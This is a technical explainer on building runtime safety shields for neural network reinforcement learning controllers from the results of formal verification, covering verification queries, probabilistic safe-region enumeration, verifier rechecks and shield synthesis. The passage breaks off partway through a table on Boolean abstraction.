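# Building runtime safety shields from the counterexamples of failed verification

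## Verification queries, counterexamples and shields

A runtime safety shield runs beside a learned controller, checks each action the controller picks, and replaces any action that would break a safety rule. Learned controllers, especially the neural networks that steer robots and drones, need shields because they can behave well for a long time and then do something dangerous on an input nobody tried. Neural network verification addresses the same weakness before deployment. A program called a verifier searches for an input on which the network breaks the rule, and either produces one or proves that none exists. Finding such an input shows that the controller is unsafe but doesn't provide a safe one to deploy. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines the two techniques by using the verifier's results to determine on which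 inputs a controller needs its shield.

### Policies that learn from reward

Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the function that maps an observed state to an action, to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

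Particle World, one of Corsi and colleagues' two test tasks, is a very simple navigation problem. An agent moves through a two-dimensional arena towards a target and must avoid walls and obstacles. It has no map, and its network receives eight numbers between 0 and 1: the distance to the closest obstacle in each of four directions, the agent's two coordinates and the target's two coordinates. The network has two hidden layers of 16 units each and four outputs, one per direction. The agent moves in the direction with the highest output, and the length of its step is that output times 0.055.

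The reward is +5 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision, and either event ends the run. This penalizes collisions but doesn't forbid them. A policy that hits a wall once in 300 runs and otherwise always reaches the target loses only about 0.02 points from an average reward near 5, so training has very little to correct. A heavier penalty makes each collision count for more, but the policy can still trade collisions against reaching the target. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that even after training, an agent that has stopped exploring and only uses the best it has learned may pick an unsafe action.

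Test runs can reveal errors but can't rule them out, because they visit finitely many inputs and the policy has to behave correctly on a continuum of them. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, note that adversarial attacks, which deliberately search for inputs that fool a network, also can't guarantee that there are no errors.

### The verification query

A verification query has three parts: a network $N$, a precondition $P$ on its inputs and a postcondition $Q$ on its outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

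$$\exists x:\; P(x) \wedge Q(N(x)).$$

The verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) if such an $x$ exists and UNSAT if none does. Because $Q$ describes the violation, SAT means that the network can violate the requirement, and the satisfying $x$ is the counterexample. Corsi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output should always exceed 30. $P$ is "true", since the rule covers every input, and $Q$ is "the output is at most 30". The input (1, 0) produces 24, so the result is SAT with (1, 0) as the counterexample.

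For Particle World the rule in words is that the agent must never step towards an obstacle by more than the distance to it. That makes four queries, one per direction. Write $X$ for the eight inputs and $Y$ for the four outputs, with index 0 for "right" in both. The query for an obstacle on the right is then:

- $P$: every input lies between 0 and 1.
- $Q$: $\operatorname{argmax}(Y) = 0$ and $Y[0] \cdot 0.055 > X[0]$.

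The first half of $Q$ holds when "right" is the chosen action, and the second half holds when the step is longer than the free space. Suppose the outputs are 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The agent then moves right by 0.8 · 0.055 = 0.044, which is safe if the obstacle is at distance 0.05. If the obstacle is at 0.03, the move is a violation, and the eight inputs that led to it are a counterexample.

In this encoding, the comparison with $X[0]$ puts an input into a condition that the textbook definition reserves for outputs. One remedy is to add a connection that copies the input to the output layer. Corsi and colleagues also typically counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a given margin. When a query with such a margin returns UNSAT, the wrong action may still win narrowly on some inputs.

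In practice, a verifier can also return a third result, "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the field's annual contest, where every query has a timeout and a tool returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or cannot decide the query. A shield builder has to treat "unknown" like SAT, because the verifier has not proved safety in that case.

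A SAT answer is easier to check than an UNSAT answer, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. Trusting an UNSAT answer means trusting the tool that produced it. The contest's rules reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation has to provide an input, which the organisers run through a reference implementation. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Even so, an "unsat" answer is not always backed by a proof. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, bases its "unsat" answers on sampled outputs, and its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound.

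Rounding can also complicate checking a counterexample. An input very close to the boundary of a property can violate it in one implementation of the network and satisfy it in another. In 2026 the organisers created a separate class for counterexamples that succeed only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed on the outputs. A tool that submits one keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's UNSAT.

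### Why the query is hard

Most units in these networks are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass a positive value through unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off. Once a solver fixes the state of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, and the solver can quickly check for a violation in that case by solving a linear program. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, which is about 4.3 billion for Particle World's 32 units.

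Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof had gaps, because it relied on guessing a violating input and checking it, without showing that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange repaired the argument by guessing whether each ReLU is on or off instead. They then showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so making a network shallower does not avoid the difficulty. Capping the number of ReLUs makes the problem polynomial in theory, but this is of little practical help when the cap is in the hundreds.

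Typical cases can be easier than the worst case, however. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule during the search for a solution. It repairs them step by step and considers a switch's two settings separately only when repair fails. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to about $2 \cdot 10^{90}$ combinations of switch settings. One of the properties is that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks of the 2026 contest, alongside image classifiers with over a hundred million parameters.

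### Five policies with a clean record

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents for Particle World with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All the agents had the same architecture and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. The researchers then selected the five best, which looked safe in testing. These agents reached the target in 91.3% to 97.3% of runs, and none collided in 100 randomly generated trials.

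The verifier returned SAT for all five. In a wider sweep of hundreds of trained models with near-perfect test results, the team found none that was safe on the whole input domain.

A SAT answer here does not by itself show that an agent would fail in actual driving. The precondition lets all eight inputs vary freely, so the verifier may return a combination of position and distances that no real arena contains. But failures do occur in the arena. When the same authors ran the five agents without a shield, they measured collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%.

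The clean record was not strong evidence of safety, because zero failures in 100 independent trials is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. If the measured collision rates are rates per trial, the worst of the five agents had a 54% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, and the best had an 81% chance. A test of several thousand trials would probably have revealed failures in all five, but it could not have reliably detected an agent that fails once in a million trials.

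### Shields

The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes shields for circuits too complex to verify and for components whose supplier doesn't share the source code. Its example is a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, and proving anything about it may be infeasible. Only three rules are critical: the two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass from one road to the other without a phase of red on both. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break a rule. In symbols, $S$ is a shield for a design $D$ and a set of properties $\varphi$ if the combination $D \circ S$ satisfies $\varphi$.

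A box that shows red on both roads forever satisfies that definition. Bloem and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, minimum interference, which means that the shield changes the output only when it has to, and then as little as possible. A shield that leaves safe actions alone is called permissive, and a shield needs to be permissive to be usable.

They build the shield from the critical rules alone, without examining how the controller works. Shielding can therefore succeed where verification fails, because three rules about traffic lights stay small however complex the controller becomes. They assumed that the design obeys its rules and wanted to be certain, whereas the five agents in Particle World are already known to violate theirs.

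*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) extended shielding to learning agents and described two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding.

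Whether pre-shielding or post-shielding is better depends mostly on the learning algorithm. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the policy, but the algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of PPO and deep Q-learning do. Post-shielding works with almost any algorithm because it overwrites the action after the policy has chosen it. During training, this can obscure which action led to a reward, unless the algorithm assigns the reward to the action that the shield executed. A policy that no longer learns doesn't have this problem, and Corsi and colleagues place their shield after the network.

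Either kind of shield needs information about the consequences of actions. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a car heading for a cliff, braking at the edge is too late. The shield has to intervene while the car can still stop, which requires a dynamics model, a description of how the environment's state changes after an action. A coarse model is enough if it is conservative. Particle World is simpler because its rule compares one step with one distance, so the shield can check an action without looking further ahead. If a state has no safe action, no shield can supply one, and Könighofer and colleagues see relaxing the safety requirement as the only practical option.

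With the shield switched on, all five Particle World agents ran without a collision, though consulting it at every step slowed them down severely.

### What a counterexample leaves open

A SAT answer gives one violating input. Storing that input and overriding the policy when it comes up again is worthless, because the agent will practically never meet exactly the same input. A ReLU network is a continuous function, and in the Particle World violation, if "right" wins outright and the step is strictly too long at $x$, both remain true at every input close enough to $x$. Each such counterexample therefore lies in a region containing infinitely many violating inputs. The verifier's answer doesn't show how far that region extends. It also doesn't show whether there are other such regions, since the search can stop at the first violating input.

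The counterexample also doesn't identify a better action. It shows that going right by 0.044 is too far when the wall is at 0.03. The query doesn't cover whether the agent should instead go right by 0.02, go up or stay put. A shield has to choose an action for every input where the policy would break the rule, including those the verifier never produced.

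## From single counterexamples to a map of unsafe regions

Verification-guided shielding locates the violating regions offline by dividing the input space into a certified region, where the policy obeys the safety property, and an uncertified region, where it may not. At deployment, the shield only has to run when the current input lies in the uncertified region.

Corsi and colleagues map the unsafe regions in four steps. They split the input space into boxes, have a verifier recheck every box that looks safe, merge the other boxes into fewer, larger ones, and rewrite the result as a logical formula.

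### A map in one dimension

A policy with a single input can illustrate how splitting works. The input $x$ is the distance to the wall ahead, from 0 to 1, and the policy steps forward by $0.5x + 0.1$. A step longer than $x$ is a violation. Since $0.5x + 0.1 > x$ exactly when $x < 0.2$, the policy is unsafe below 0.2 and safe everywhere else.

A verifier doesn't report this threshold. For the whole interval it returns SAT and one counterexample, such as $x = 0.1$, where the step of 0.15 is too long. The builder can then cut the interval in half, query both halves, and keep cutting wherever safe and unsafe inputs are still mixed:

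| Query | Interval | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | SAT | split |
| 2 | [0.5, 1] | UNSAT | certified |
| 3 | [0, 0.5] | SAT | split |
| 4 | [0.25, 0.5] | UNSAT | certified |
| 5 | [0, 0.25] | SAT | stop here, or split |
| 6 | [0, 0.125] | SAT | unsafe throughout |
| 7 | [0.125, 0.25] | SAT | split |
| 8 | [0.125, 0.1875] | SAT | unsafe throughout |
| 9 | [0.1875, 0.25] | SAT | split |
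| 10 | [0.1875, 0.21875] | SAT | stop, uncertified |
| 11 | [0.21875, 0.25] | UNSAT | certified |

If the search stops after five queries, [0, 0.25] remains uncertified. Four fifths of that interval is unsafe, and the shield would run needlessly on the rest. Six more queries shrink the uncertified interval only to [0, 0.21875]. Further queries would bring its upper end closer to 0.2 but never reach it, because repeated halving produces only fractions whose denominator is a power of two. Some interval always straddles the threshold, so the search needs a minimum interval size at which it stops splitting. A straddling interval of that size has to count as uncertified. If [0.1875, 0.21875] counted as safe, the policy would run unshielded at a distance of 0.19, where it steps 0.195 and hits the wall.

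The table leaves out the queries needed to confirm that an interval is entirely unsafe. SAT for [0, 0.125] only shows that at least one input there violates the rule. To know that the whole interval is unsafe and needs no further cuts, the builder has to run the opposite query, which checks whether the policy obeys the rule anywhere in the interval. Adding that query wherever the first one returns SAT raises the total from 11 queries to 19.

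In this one-input example, the border between safe and unsafe is a single point, so only one interval of each size contains it. With two inputs, the border is a curve, and halving the sides of the boxes roughly doubles the number of boxes it crosses. With the eight inputs of Particle World, each halving can multiply that number by $2^7 = 128$.

### Why an exact map is out of reach

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that uses this two-query bisection to compute the exact violation rate, the share of inputs on which a network breaks its property. In the paper's toy example, a network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, each rounded to two decimals. Of the 101 · 101 = 10,201 possible input pairs, the algorithm counts 8,951 as violations, or 87.7%.

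The method works with any sound and complete verifier, but it calls the verifier at every split, so its running time grows quickly. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, it took between three and four hours. With five inputs and the same hidden layers, it had not finished after 24 hours.

A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth. Deciding whether a violating input exists is already NP-complete, and counting the violating inputs is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as finding how many true/false assignments satisfy a logical formula. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in #P, and researchers don't expect any #P-complete problem to have a polynomial-time algorithm.

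The proof reuses the construction that Katz and colleagues used to show that verification is NP-hard. The construction translates a logical formula into a network that has a violating input exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Marzari and colleagues observed that it pairs satisfying assignments and violating inputs one to one. The two counts are therefore equal, so counting violating inputs is at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments. The argument depends on this pairing because the counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't automatically #P-complete.

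Listing all safe regions exactly is at least as hard as counting, and therefore also #P-hard, because adding up the sizes of the listed boxes gives the count. Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a constant-factor approximation of the size of the safe region.

Randomised methods can estimate the size of the unsafe region. CountingProVe, an approximate counter from the same paper, put the violation rate of one ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network between 2.35% and 5.22% with at least 99% confidence. Such a rate helps in choosing between two networks that both fail verification, but it doesn't give the locations of the violations, which a shield needs.

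### Sampling a box instead of proving it safe

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an approximate method for locating these regions. Its algorithm, ε-ProVe, keeps the bisection but replaces the verifier with random samples. Corsi and colleagues use ε-ProVe for the splitting step.

ε-ProVe first reduces the property to the sign of one number. If the rule is that output $y_1$ must stay below output $y_2$, an extra layer computes $y^* = y_2 - y_1$, and a negative $y^*$ marks a violation. For Particle World's rule about an obstacle on the right, $y^*$ could be the larger of two margins: the amount by which the best other direction beats "right", and the amount by which the free space exceeds the step. Both margins are negative exactly when the agent moves right and the step is too long.

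For each box, the algorithm draws $n$ random inputs, runs the network on them and records the lowest and highest $y^*$. If the lowest value is at least 0, no sample was a violation and the box goes on the safe list. If the highest value is below 0, every sample was a violation and the box goes on the unsafe list. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the box and repeats the process on each part. It stops splitting at a minimum size ε, and boxes that are still mixed at that size stay off the safe list.

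The sampled range of outputs can be narrower than the true range but never wider. Many verifiers instead compute a range that is too wide, so they may fail to certify a safe box but never certify an unsafe one. ε-ProVe's range takes much less computation, but it can miss violating inputs that lie between the samples.

How much can the samples miss? Suppose that more than a share $1 - R$ of a box is unsafe. Each random sample then lands in the safe part with probability below $R$, and all $n$ samples do so with probability below $R^n$. If $n$ samples show no violation, the statement "at least a share $R$ of this box is safe" therefore has the confidence

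$$\alpha = 1 - R^n.$$

Marzari and colleagues take this result from work on statistical tolerance limits that Samuel Wilks published in 1942. It needs no assumption about the network's shape or size. A map has many boxes, however, and the statement should hold for all of them at once. With $m$ boxes and independent samples in each, the joint confidence is $(1 - R^n)^m$. Solving for $n$ gives the number of samples that each box needs:

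$$n \;\ge\; \log_R\!\left(1 - \alpha^{1/m}\right) \;=\; \frac{\ln\left(1 - \alpha^{1/m}\right)}{\ln R}.$$

Marzari and colleagues use $R$ = 99.5% and $\alpha$ = 99.9%, which requires 1,379 samples for a single box and 3,216 per box for 10,000 boxes. They take 3,500 per box, enough for about 41,000 boxes. The required number of samples per box grows only logarithmically with the number of boxes, but raising $R$ from 99.5% to 99.95% multiplies it by ten. No finite number of samples reaches $R$ = 100%.

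The same theorem bounds how much of the safe region the algorithm finds. If the true safe region can be divided into boxes whose sides are all at least $k\varepsilon$ long, then ε-ProVe finds at least a fraction $\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^d$ of it, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Fitting a box to a grid of cell size ε loses at most one cell at each end of each side, so at least $k - 2$ out of $k$ cells remain in every dimension. For $k = 20$, the bound is 81% with two inputs and 43% with eight.

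This half of the theorem also requires $R > 1 - \varepsilon^d$, which is hard to meet when there are many input dimensions. With $R$ = 99.5% and eight dimensions, ε would have to exceed 0.51, over half the width of the input space. No box with sides of $3\varepsilon$ fits into that space, so at these settings the coverage bound guarantees nothing for a network like Particle World's. Safe inputs that the algorithm overlooks only receive a shield they don't need, so losing this bound isn't dangerous. The bound on unsafe inputs in a "safe" box doesn't depend on this condition.

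In experiments the algorithm recovered nearly all of the safe region. On a two-input network whose exact safe share was 79.1%, it found 335 boxes covering 78.5% in under a second. Across all the benchmarks, which included ACAS Xu networks and a robot controller with 22 inputs, the safe share it found was on average 1.27% lower than the reference value. For a shield, the size of the remaining region matters more. On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe marked 97.47% of the inputs as safe, while the true share, estimated from a million random samples, was 99.25%. The shield would then have to cover 2.53% of the inputs instead of 0.75%, more than three times as much as necessary.

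The number of boxes depends on where each mixed box is cut. Marzari and colleagues compared five rules for choosing the cut and adopted the one that cuts at the point that best separates safe samples from unsafe ones. On the same ACAS Xu network, this rule produced 2,462 safe boxes, whereas two rules that picked the dimension at random produced 22,853 and 31,515.

### Rechecking the safe boxes with a verifier

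A box on the safe list may still contain violations. Sampling works well for the one-dimensional policy because the unsafe share of the straddling interval cycles through 20%, 40%, 80% and 60%, never falling below 20%. Thin unsafe regions are harder to detect. If 0.1% of a box is unsafe, 500 random samples all miss it with probability $0.999^{500}$, about 61%. With 3,500 samples the probability is still 3%, so a map with a thousand such boxes would contain about 30 false "safe" labels.

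Marzari and colleagues found errors of this kind when they checked their own output. They ran an exact counting method on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had marked as safe for one two-input network. It found no violations in 250 of them, but 0.031% and 0.0488% of the volume of the other two was unsafe. They read this as confirmation of their theorem, and the result is consistent with it, since $R$ = 99.5% allows up to 0.5% of each box to be unsafe. The errors are also unsurprising given the sample size, because 3,500 samples miss unsafe regions of those two sizes with probabilities of about 34% and 18%. But a policy that runs without a shield in those two boxes can break its safety rule.

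Corsi and colleagues therefore pass every box on the safe list to Marabou, a verifier that is sound (its UNSAT answers are correct) and complete (it always reaches an answer, given enough time). An UNSAT result proves the box safe, and a SAT result moves it to the unsafe list. Boxes already on the unsafe list need no recheck, because each contains a sampled input on which the policy broke the rule.

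After this step the guarantee no longer depends on $n$, $R$ or $\alpha$. Too few samples lead to more SAT results and a larger uncertified region, but not to a false certificate. The sampling is still worthwhile because it directs the verifier to boxes that are probably UNSAT. A bisection that used only the verifier would spend many of its queries on large mixed boxes that it then has to split. Queries on small boxes also tend to be easier, because many of the network's ReLUs stay either on or off across the whole box, which leaves the solver fewer combinations to consider. Even so, the recheck is by far the slowest offline step.

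Corsi and colleagues relabel the whole box after a SAT result, which is crude. If 0.031% of a box is unsafe, the 99.969% on which the policy behaves correctly also goes on the unsafe list. Splitting the box again and querying the parts would keep most of that region off the list, but would take more queries.

Their published pseudocode removes a box from the safe list only if the verifier returns SAT. Followed literally, it would leave a box on the safe list without a proof if the query hit its three-hour limit. Anyone who reimplements it should put such a box on the unsafe list.

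To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the recheck for their other test task, Mapless Navigation. In this task, a simulated robot steers towards a target using only seven distance readings and the target's relative position. The certified region for this task is based on sampling alone, so it has ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee rather than the proof that covers Particle World.

### A map drawn around recorded failures

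A map of unsafe regions can start from observed failures rather than the whole input space. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) record the states in which the policy collided during training. They then write a safety property for the neighbourhood of each recorded state and use the enumeration method of ε-ProVe to find the unsafe regions inside that neighbourhood. The safe set is what remains after they subtract these regions.

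They use the map to build a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. At each step, an added layer solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest change to the policy's speed and turning rate that keeps the robot inside the safe set. On a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, three policies trained with a safety constraint collided in 24.9% of runs on average. With the added layer, they had no collisions over ten trajectories, and the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100%.

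The experiment covers only ten trajectories and doesn't isolate the map's contribution. The barrier function also keeps the robot away from obstacles its sensors currently detect, which could prevent many collisions without any map. The method also has no verifier in the loop. The authors argue that their use of the enumeration is conservative, since mistaking safe areas for unsafe ones is acceptable and only mistaking unsafe areas for safe ones would compromise safety. But sampling can cause that second error too, as the two faulty boxes out of 252 show.

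When the safe set is defined by subtraction, the list of unsafe regions must also include the mixed boxes. In the one-dimensional example, the intervals that are unsafe throughout cover [0, 0.1875]. Subtracting only those would leave the strip between 0.1875 and 0.2 in the safe set, even though the policy violates its rule everywhere in that strip.

### Merging boxes

After the recheck, the Particle World map has a region certified by proof and a list of uncertified boxes, about 60,000 per policy on average. The list is correct, but the system must check at every time step whether the current input lies in one of the boxes, and searching tens of thousands of them could take up the time the map is supposed to save.

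Corsi and colleagues shorten the list with agglomerative clustering, a standard technique that starts with each box in its own cluster and repeatedly joins nearby clusters. Each resulting cluster becomes one larger region that contains all its boxes.

For example, a space with two inputs might have two uncertified boxes, [0, 0.25] × [0, 0.25] and [0.5, 0.75] × [0, 0.25]. Each has an area of 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. The smallest box containing both is [0, 0.75] × [0, 0.25], with an area of 0.1875. Merging them leaves one box to check instead of two but increases the shielded area by 50%, because the merged box includes the gap between them.

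The merge is sound because it only removes inputs from the certified region, and the proofs for the remaining inputs still hold. When the agent enters the gap, the shield checks an action that was already safe and leaves it unchanged, which takes extra computing time but does not reduce safety. Merging certified boxes in the same way would be unsound, because a box drawn around two of them could contain inputs that no proof covers.

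The waste can be much greater with more inputs. If two equal cubes touch only at a corner, the smallest box around both has twice their combined area with two inputs, but 128 times their combined volume with eight. A clustering method therefore has to be selective about what it joins, and a shorter list isn't always better. The effect of the added space also depends on how often the agent passes through it, so volume is only a rough guide.

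### Compressing without adding area

The last offline step rewrites the list as a logical formula and simplifies it. A box is a set of inequalities that must all hold, and the uncertified region is the statement that at least one box contains the input. Two neighbouring boxes give

$$(0 \le x_1 \le 0.25 \,\wedge\, 0 \le x_2 \le 0.25) \;\vee\; (0.25 \le x_1 \le 0.5 \,\wedge\, 0 \le x_2 \le 0.25),$$

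where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". An equivalent and shorter formula is $0 \le x_1 \le 0.5 \,\wedge\, 0 \le x_2 \le 0.25$. Unlike clustering, this adds no area, because both formulas describe exactly the same inputs. It shortens the description most when boxes overlap or share a side.

Corsi and colleagues simplified their formulas with Z3, a solver for logical formulas that involve numbers. They showed that this simplification can handle maps with thousands of regions, but left it out of their evaluation because checking the formula at runtime was slightly slower than checking the complete list of regions. They attribute the efficiency of the simplification largely to the task and the solver. Checking the list also has the advantage of requiring only comparisons between numbers. The overhead they report for verification-guided shielding therefore comes from splitting, rechecking and clustering,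 and does not include the formula.

Compression that adds no area has worked better in a related problem. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that builds shields for systems whose state changes continuously but can also jump, such as a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion. The tool divides the state space into a regular grid and stores which actions are safe in each cell. With 1,300 steps of velocity, 550 steps of height and two modes (in the air or stopped), the ball's grid has 1,430,000 cells.

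Many neighbouring cells allow the same actions, so an algorithm called CAAP merges them into larger regions. It extends a region in one dimension at a time as long as three conditions hold. All cells in the extended region must allow the same actions, the region must not overlap one that is already finished, and it must not cut an older region so that the remainder is no longer a box. The result is a decision tree, a sequence of comparisons such as "is the velocity below 2?" that ends in a set of allowed actions. The tree permits the same actions as the grid in every state.

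| System | Cells before | Regions after |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 |

The bouncing ball is a favourable case because half of its cells belong to the stopped mode and are all unsafe. CAAP is greedy, so it may miss a smaller tree. Still, the maps for three of the four systems shrank by a factor of several hundred without any state changing its label, which suggests that much of the detail in such maps is redundant.

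Exact compression also preserves any errors in the original shield. Brorholt and colleagues fill their grid by simulating the system from a few evenly spaced points in each cell, so the shield is already an approximation before CAAP compresses it. In 10,000 simulated runs of the ball, a policy trained under the compressed shield produced no failures, which bounds the failure rate at 0.053% with 99% confidence. This is statistical evidence, like ε-ProVe's, and a proof would require something like the Marabou recheck.

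A regular grid would not suit Particle World, because eight inputs with only 100 steps each would give $10^{16}$ cells. ε-ProVe makes its boxes small only where safe and unsafe inputs are mixed. CAAP could use these boxes, since it accepts any division of the space that a decision tree can describe, and ε-ProVe's successive splits form such a tree. With the labels "certified" and "uncertified" in place of sets of actions, CAAP could shorten the map without enlarging the shielded area. Even the uncompressed tree could replace a long list, because finding the box that contains an input takes one comparison per split on the way down, or about 16 comparisons in a balanced tree with 60,000 boxes.

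## What the deployed shield does at each time step

At deployment, the system uses the finished map once per time step to decide whether the policy's action needs a check. The whole loop fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
repeat at every time step:
    x = current state
    a = policy(x)
    if x is in the uncertified region:        (membership check)
        consult the shield:
            if a breaks the safety property at x:
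                a = a safe replacement        (intervention)
    execute a
```

Corsi and colleagues use one component to both check and replace the action. The membership check depends only on the state, so it can run while the network is computing the action.

The one-dimensional policy, which steps forward by $0.5x + 0.1$ at distance $x$ from a wall, can take every path through this loop. Suppose the builder stopped after five queries, so that [0, 0.25] is uncertified:

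| Distance $x$ | Policy's step | Region | Shield | Executed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | certified | not consulted | 0.4 |
| 0.22 | 0.21 | uncertified | consulted, no change | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | uncertified | intervenes | at most 0.1 |

At 0.22 the policy is safe, but the map is too coarse to show it, so the system takes time to run a check that changes nothing. At 0.1 the step is too long, so the shield has to choose one between 0 and 0.1.

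The map saves no time in this example, because comparing the step with the distance is as fast as comparing the distance with 0.25. It helps when the shield is slow to consult. Corsi and colleagues' shields encode 1,000 logical formulas for each of their two tasks, and checking an action against them takes far longer than running the small network.

Skipping the shield in the certified region also requires a property that concerns only the current step, as the collision rules in Particle World do. A rule such as "after a sharp turn, drive slowly for three steps" requires the shield to keep a record of past turns. If the robot turned in the certified region and the shield didn't record it, the shield's memory would be out of date when the robot entered the uncertified region. A shield with memory therefore has to record every step, even when it doesn't check the action. For such rules, the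 verifier would also have to prove more than a property of single actions.

### Where the replacement comes from

Counterexamples don't contain safe actions, so the shield has to get its replacement action from another source. In the one-dimensional example, the limit of 0.1 comes from the safety property. In general, a shield derives its replacements from the property and a dynamics model, without using the network. All five Particle World agents can therefore share one shield, although each needs its own map. Retraining an agent invalidates its map but not the shield. Alternatively, the shield can hand control to a fallback controller, such as a simple linear one that the builder has verified in advance.

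When an action can make a collision unavoidable several steps later, shield builders treat the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes the standard version. In each turn, the controller picks an action, and the environment picks the next state from those the action can lead to. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every disturbance the model allows. The controller wins if the safety property holds forever. The states from which it can guarantee a win form the winning region.

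The algorithm that finds this region works backwards from the violations. In each state, it deletes every action that could break the property. A state with no actions left is losing, even if it doesn't itself break the property. The algorithm then deletes every action that could lead to a losing state, which can create new losing states, and repeats this until nothing changes. It always finishes because there are finitely many states and it can delete each action in each state only once.

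For example, a car approaches a wall on a road divided into cells, and its speed is the number of cells it moves per step. At the start of each step, it can keep its speed or change it by 1. It crashes when its distance to the wall falls to 0. At distance 1 and speed 2, the car can slow only to speed 1, which takes it into the wall, so in the first round the algorithm marks this state as losing. At distance 3 and speed 3, the car can slow to speed 2, but it then arrives at distance 1 with speed 2, so the second round marks this state as losing too. At distance 4 and speed 3, the car can still stop in time.

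Wind makes the winning region smaller. If a gust can push a moving car up to one extra cell per step, the car needs more room at every speed above 1:

| Speed | Minimum distance without wind | Minimum distance with wind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 |

The actions left after the deletions form the most permissive shield possible. The shield forbids an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee under the model.

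The state in this example includes the car's speed. If the state contained only the position, the shield would need to remember earlier positions to enforce a limit on speed changes. Cano and colleagues prove that for a limit on the $k$-th derivative of position (speed for $k = 1$, acceleration for $k = 2$), the $k$ most recent positions are always enough, and $k - 1$ can be too few.

### Shields for numeric inputs

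The backward algorithm needs a finite number of states, but the inputs in Particle World are continuous. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends shields to numeric inputs, and Corsi and colleagues build their shields with this technique.

Shield builders often write safety properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as □ ("at every step") and ○ ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. Its basic statements, such as "the robot is in the corridor", are either true or false. LTL modulo theories replaces them with comparisons between numbers. The "theory" determines which numbers and operations are available, for example integers with addition.

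Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, use an example with two integers. The environment chooses $x$, the controller responds with $y$, and the property is

$$\square\big[(x < 2 \rightarrow \bigcirc(y > 1)) \;\wedge\; (x \ge 2 \rightarrow y < x)\big].$$

Whenever $x$ is below 2, the next $y$ must be above 1; otherwise, the current $y$ must be below $x$.

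There are infinitely many values of $x$ and $y$, but the property depends only on three comparisons: $x < 2$, $y > 1$ and $y < x$. A method called Boolean abstraction replaces each comparison with a true/false variable. This alone would give the controller too much freedom, because it could make all three comparisons true at once, which no integers can do. The method therefore adds a formula that lists which combinations the controller can actually achieve:

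| Environment's choice | Combinations open to the controller |
|---|---|
| $x < 2$ | $y > 1$ and $y \ge x$; $\;y \le 1$ and $y < x$; $\;y \le 1$ and $y \ge x$ |
| $x = 2$ | $y > 1$ and $y \ge x$; $\;y \le 1$ and $y < x$ |
| $x > 2$ | $y > 1$ and $y < x$; $\;y > 1$ and $y \ge x$; $\;y \le 1$ and $y < x$ |

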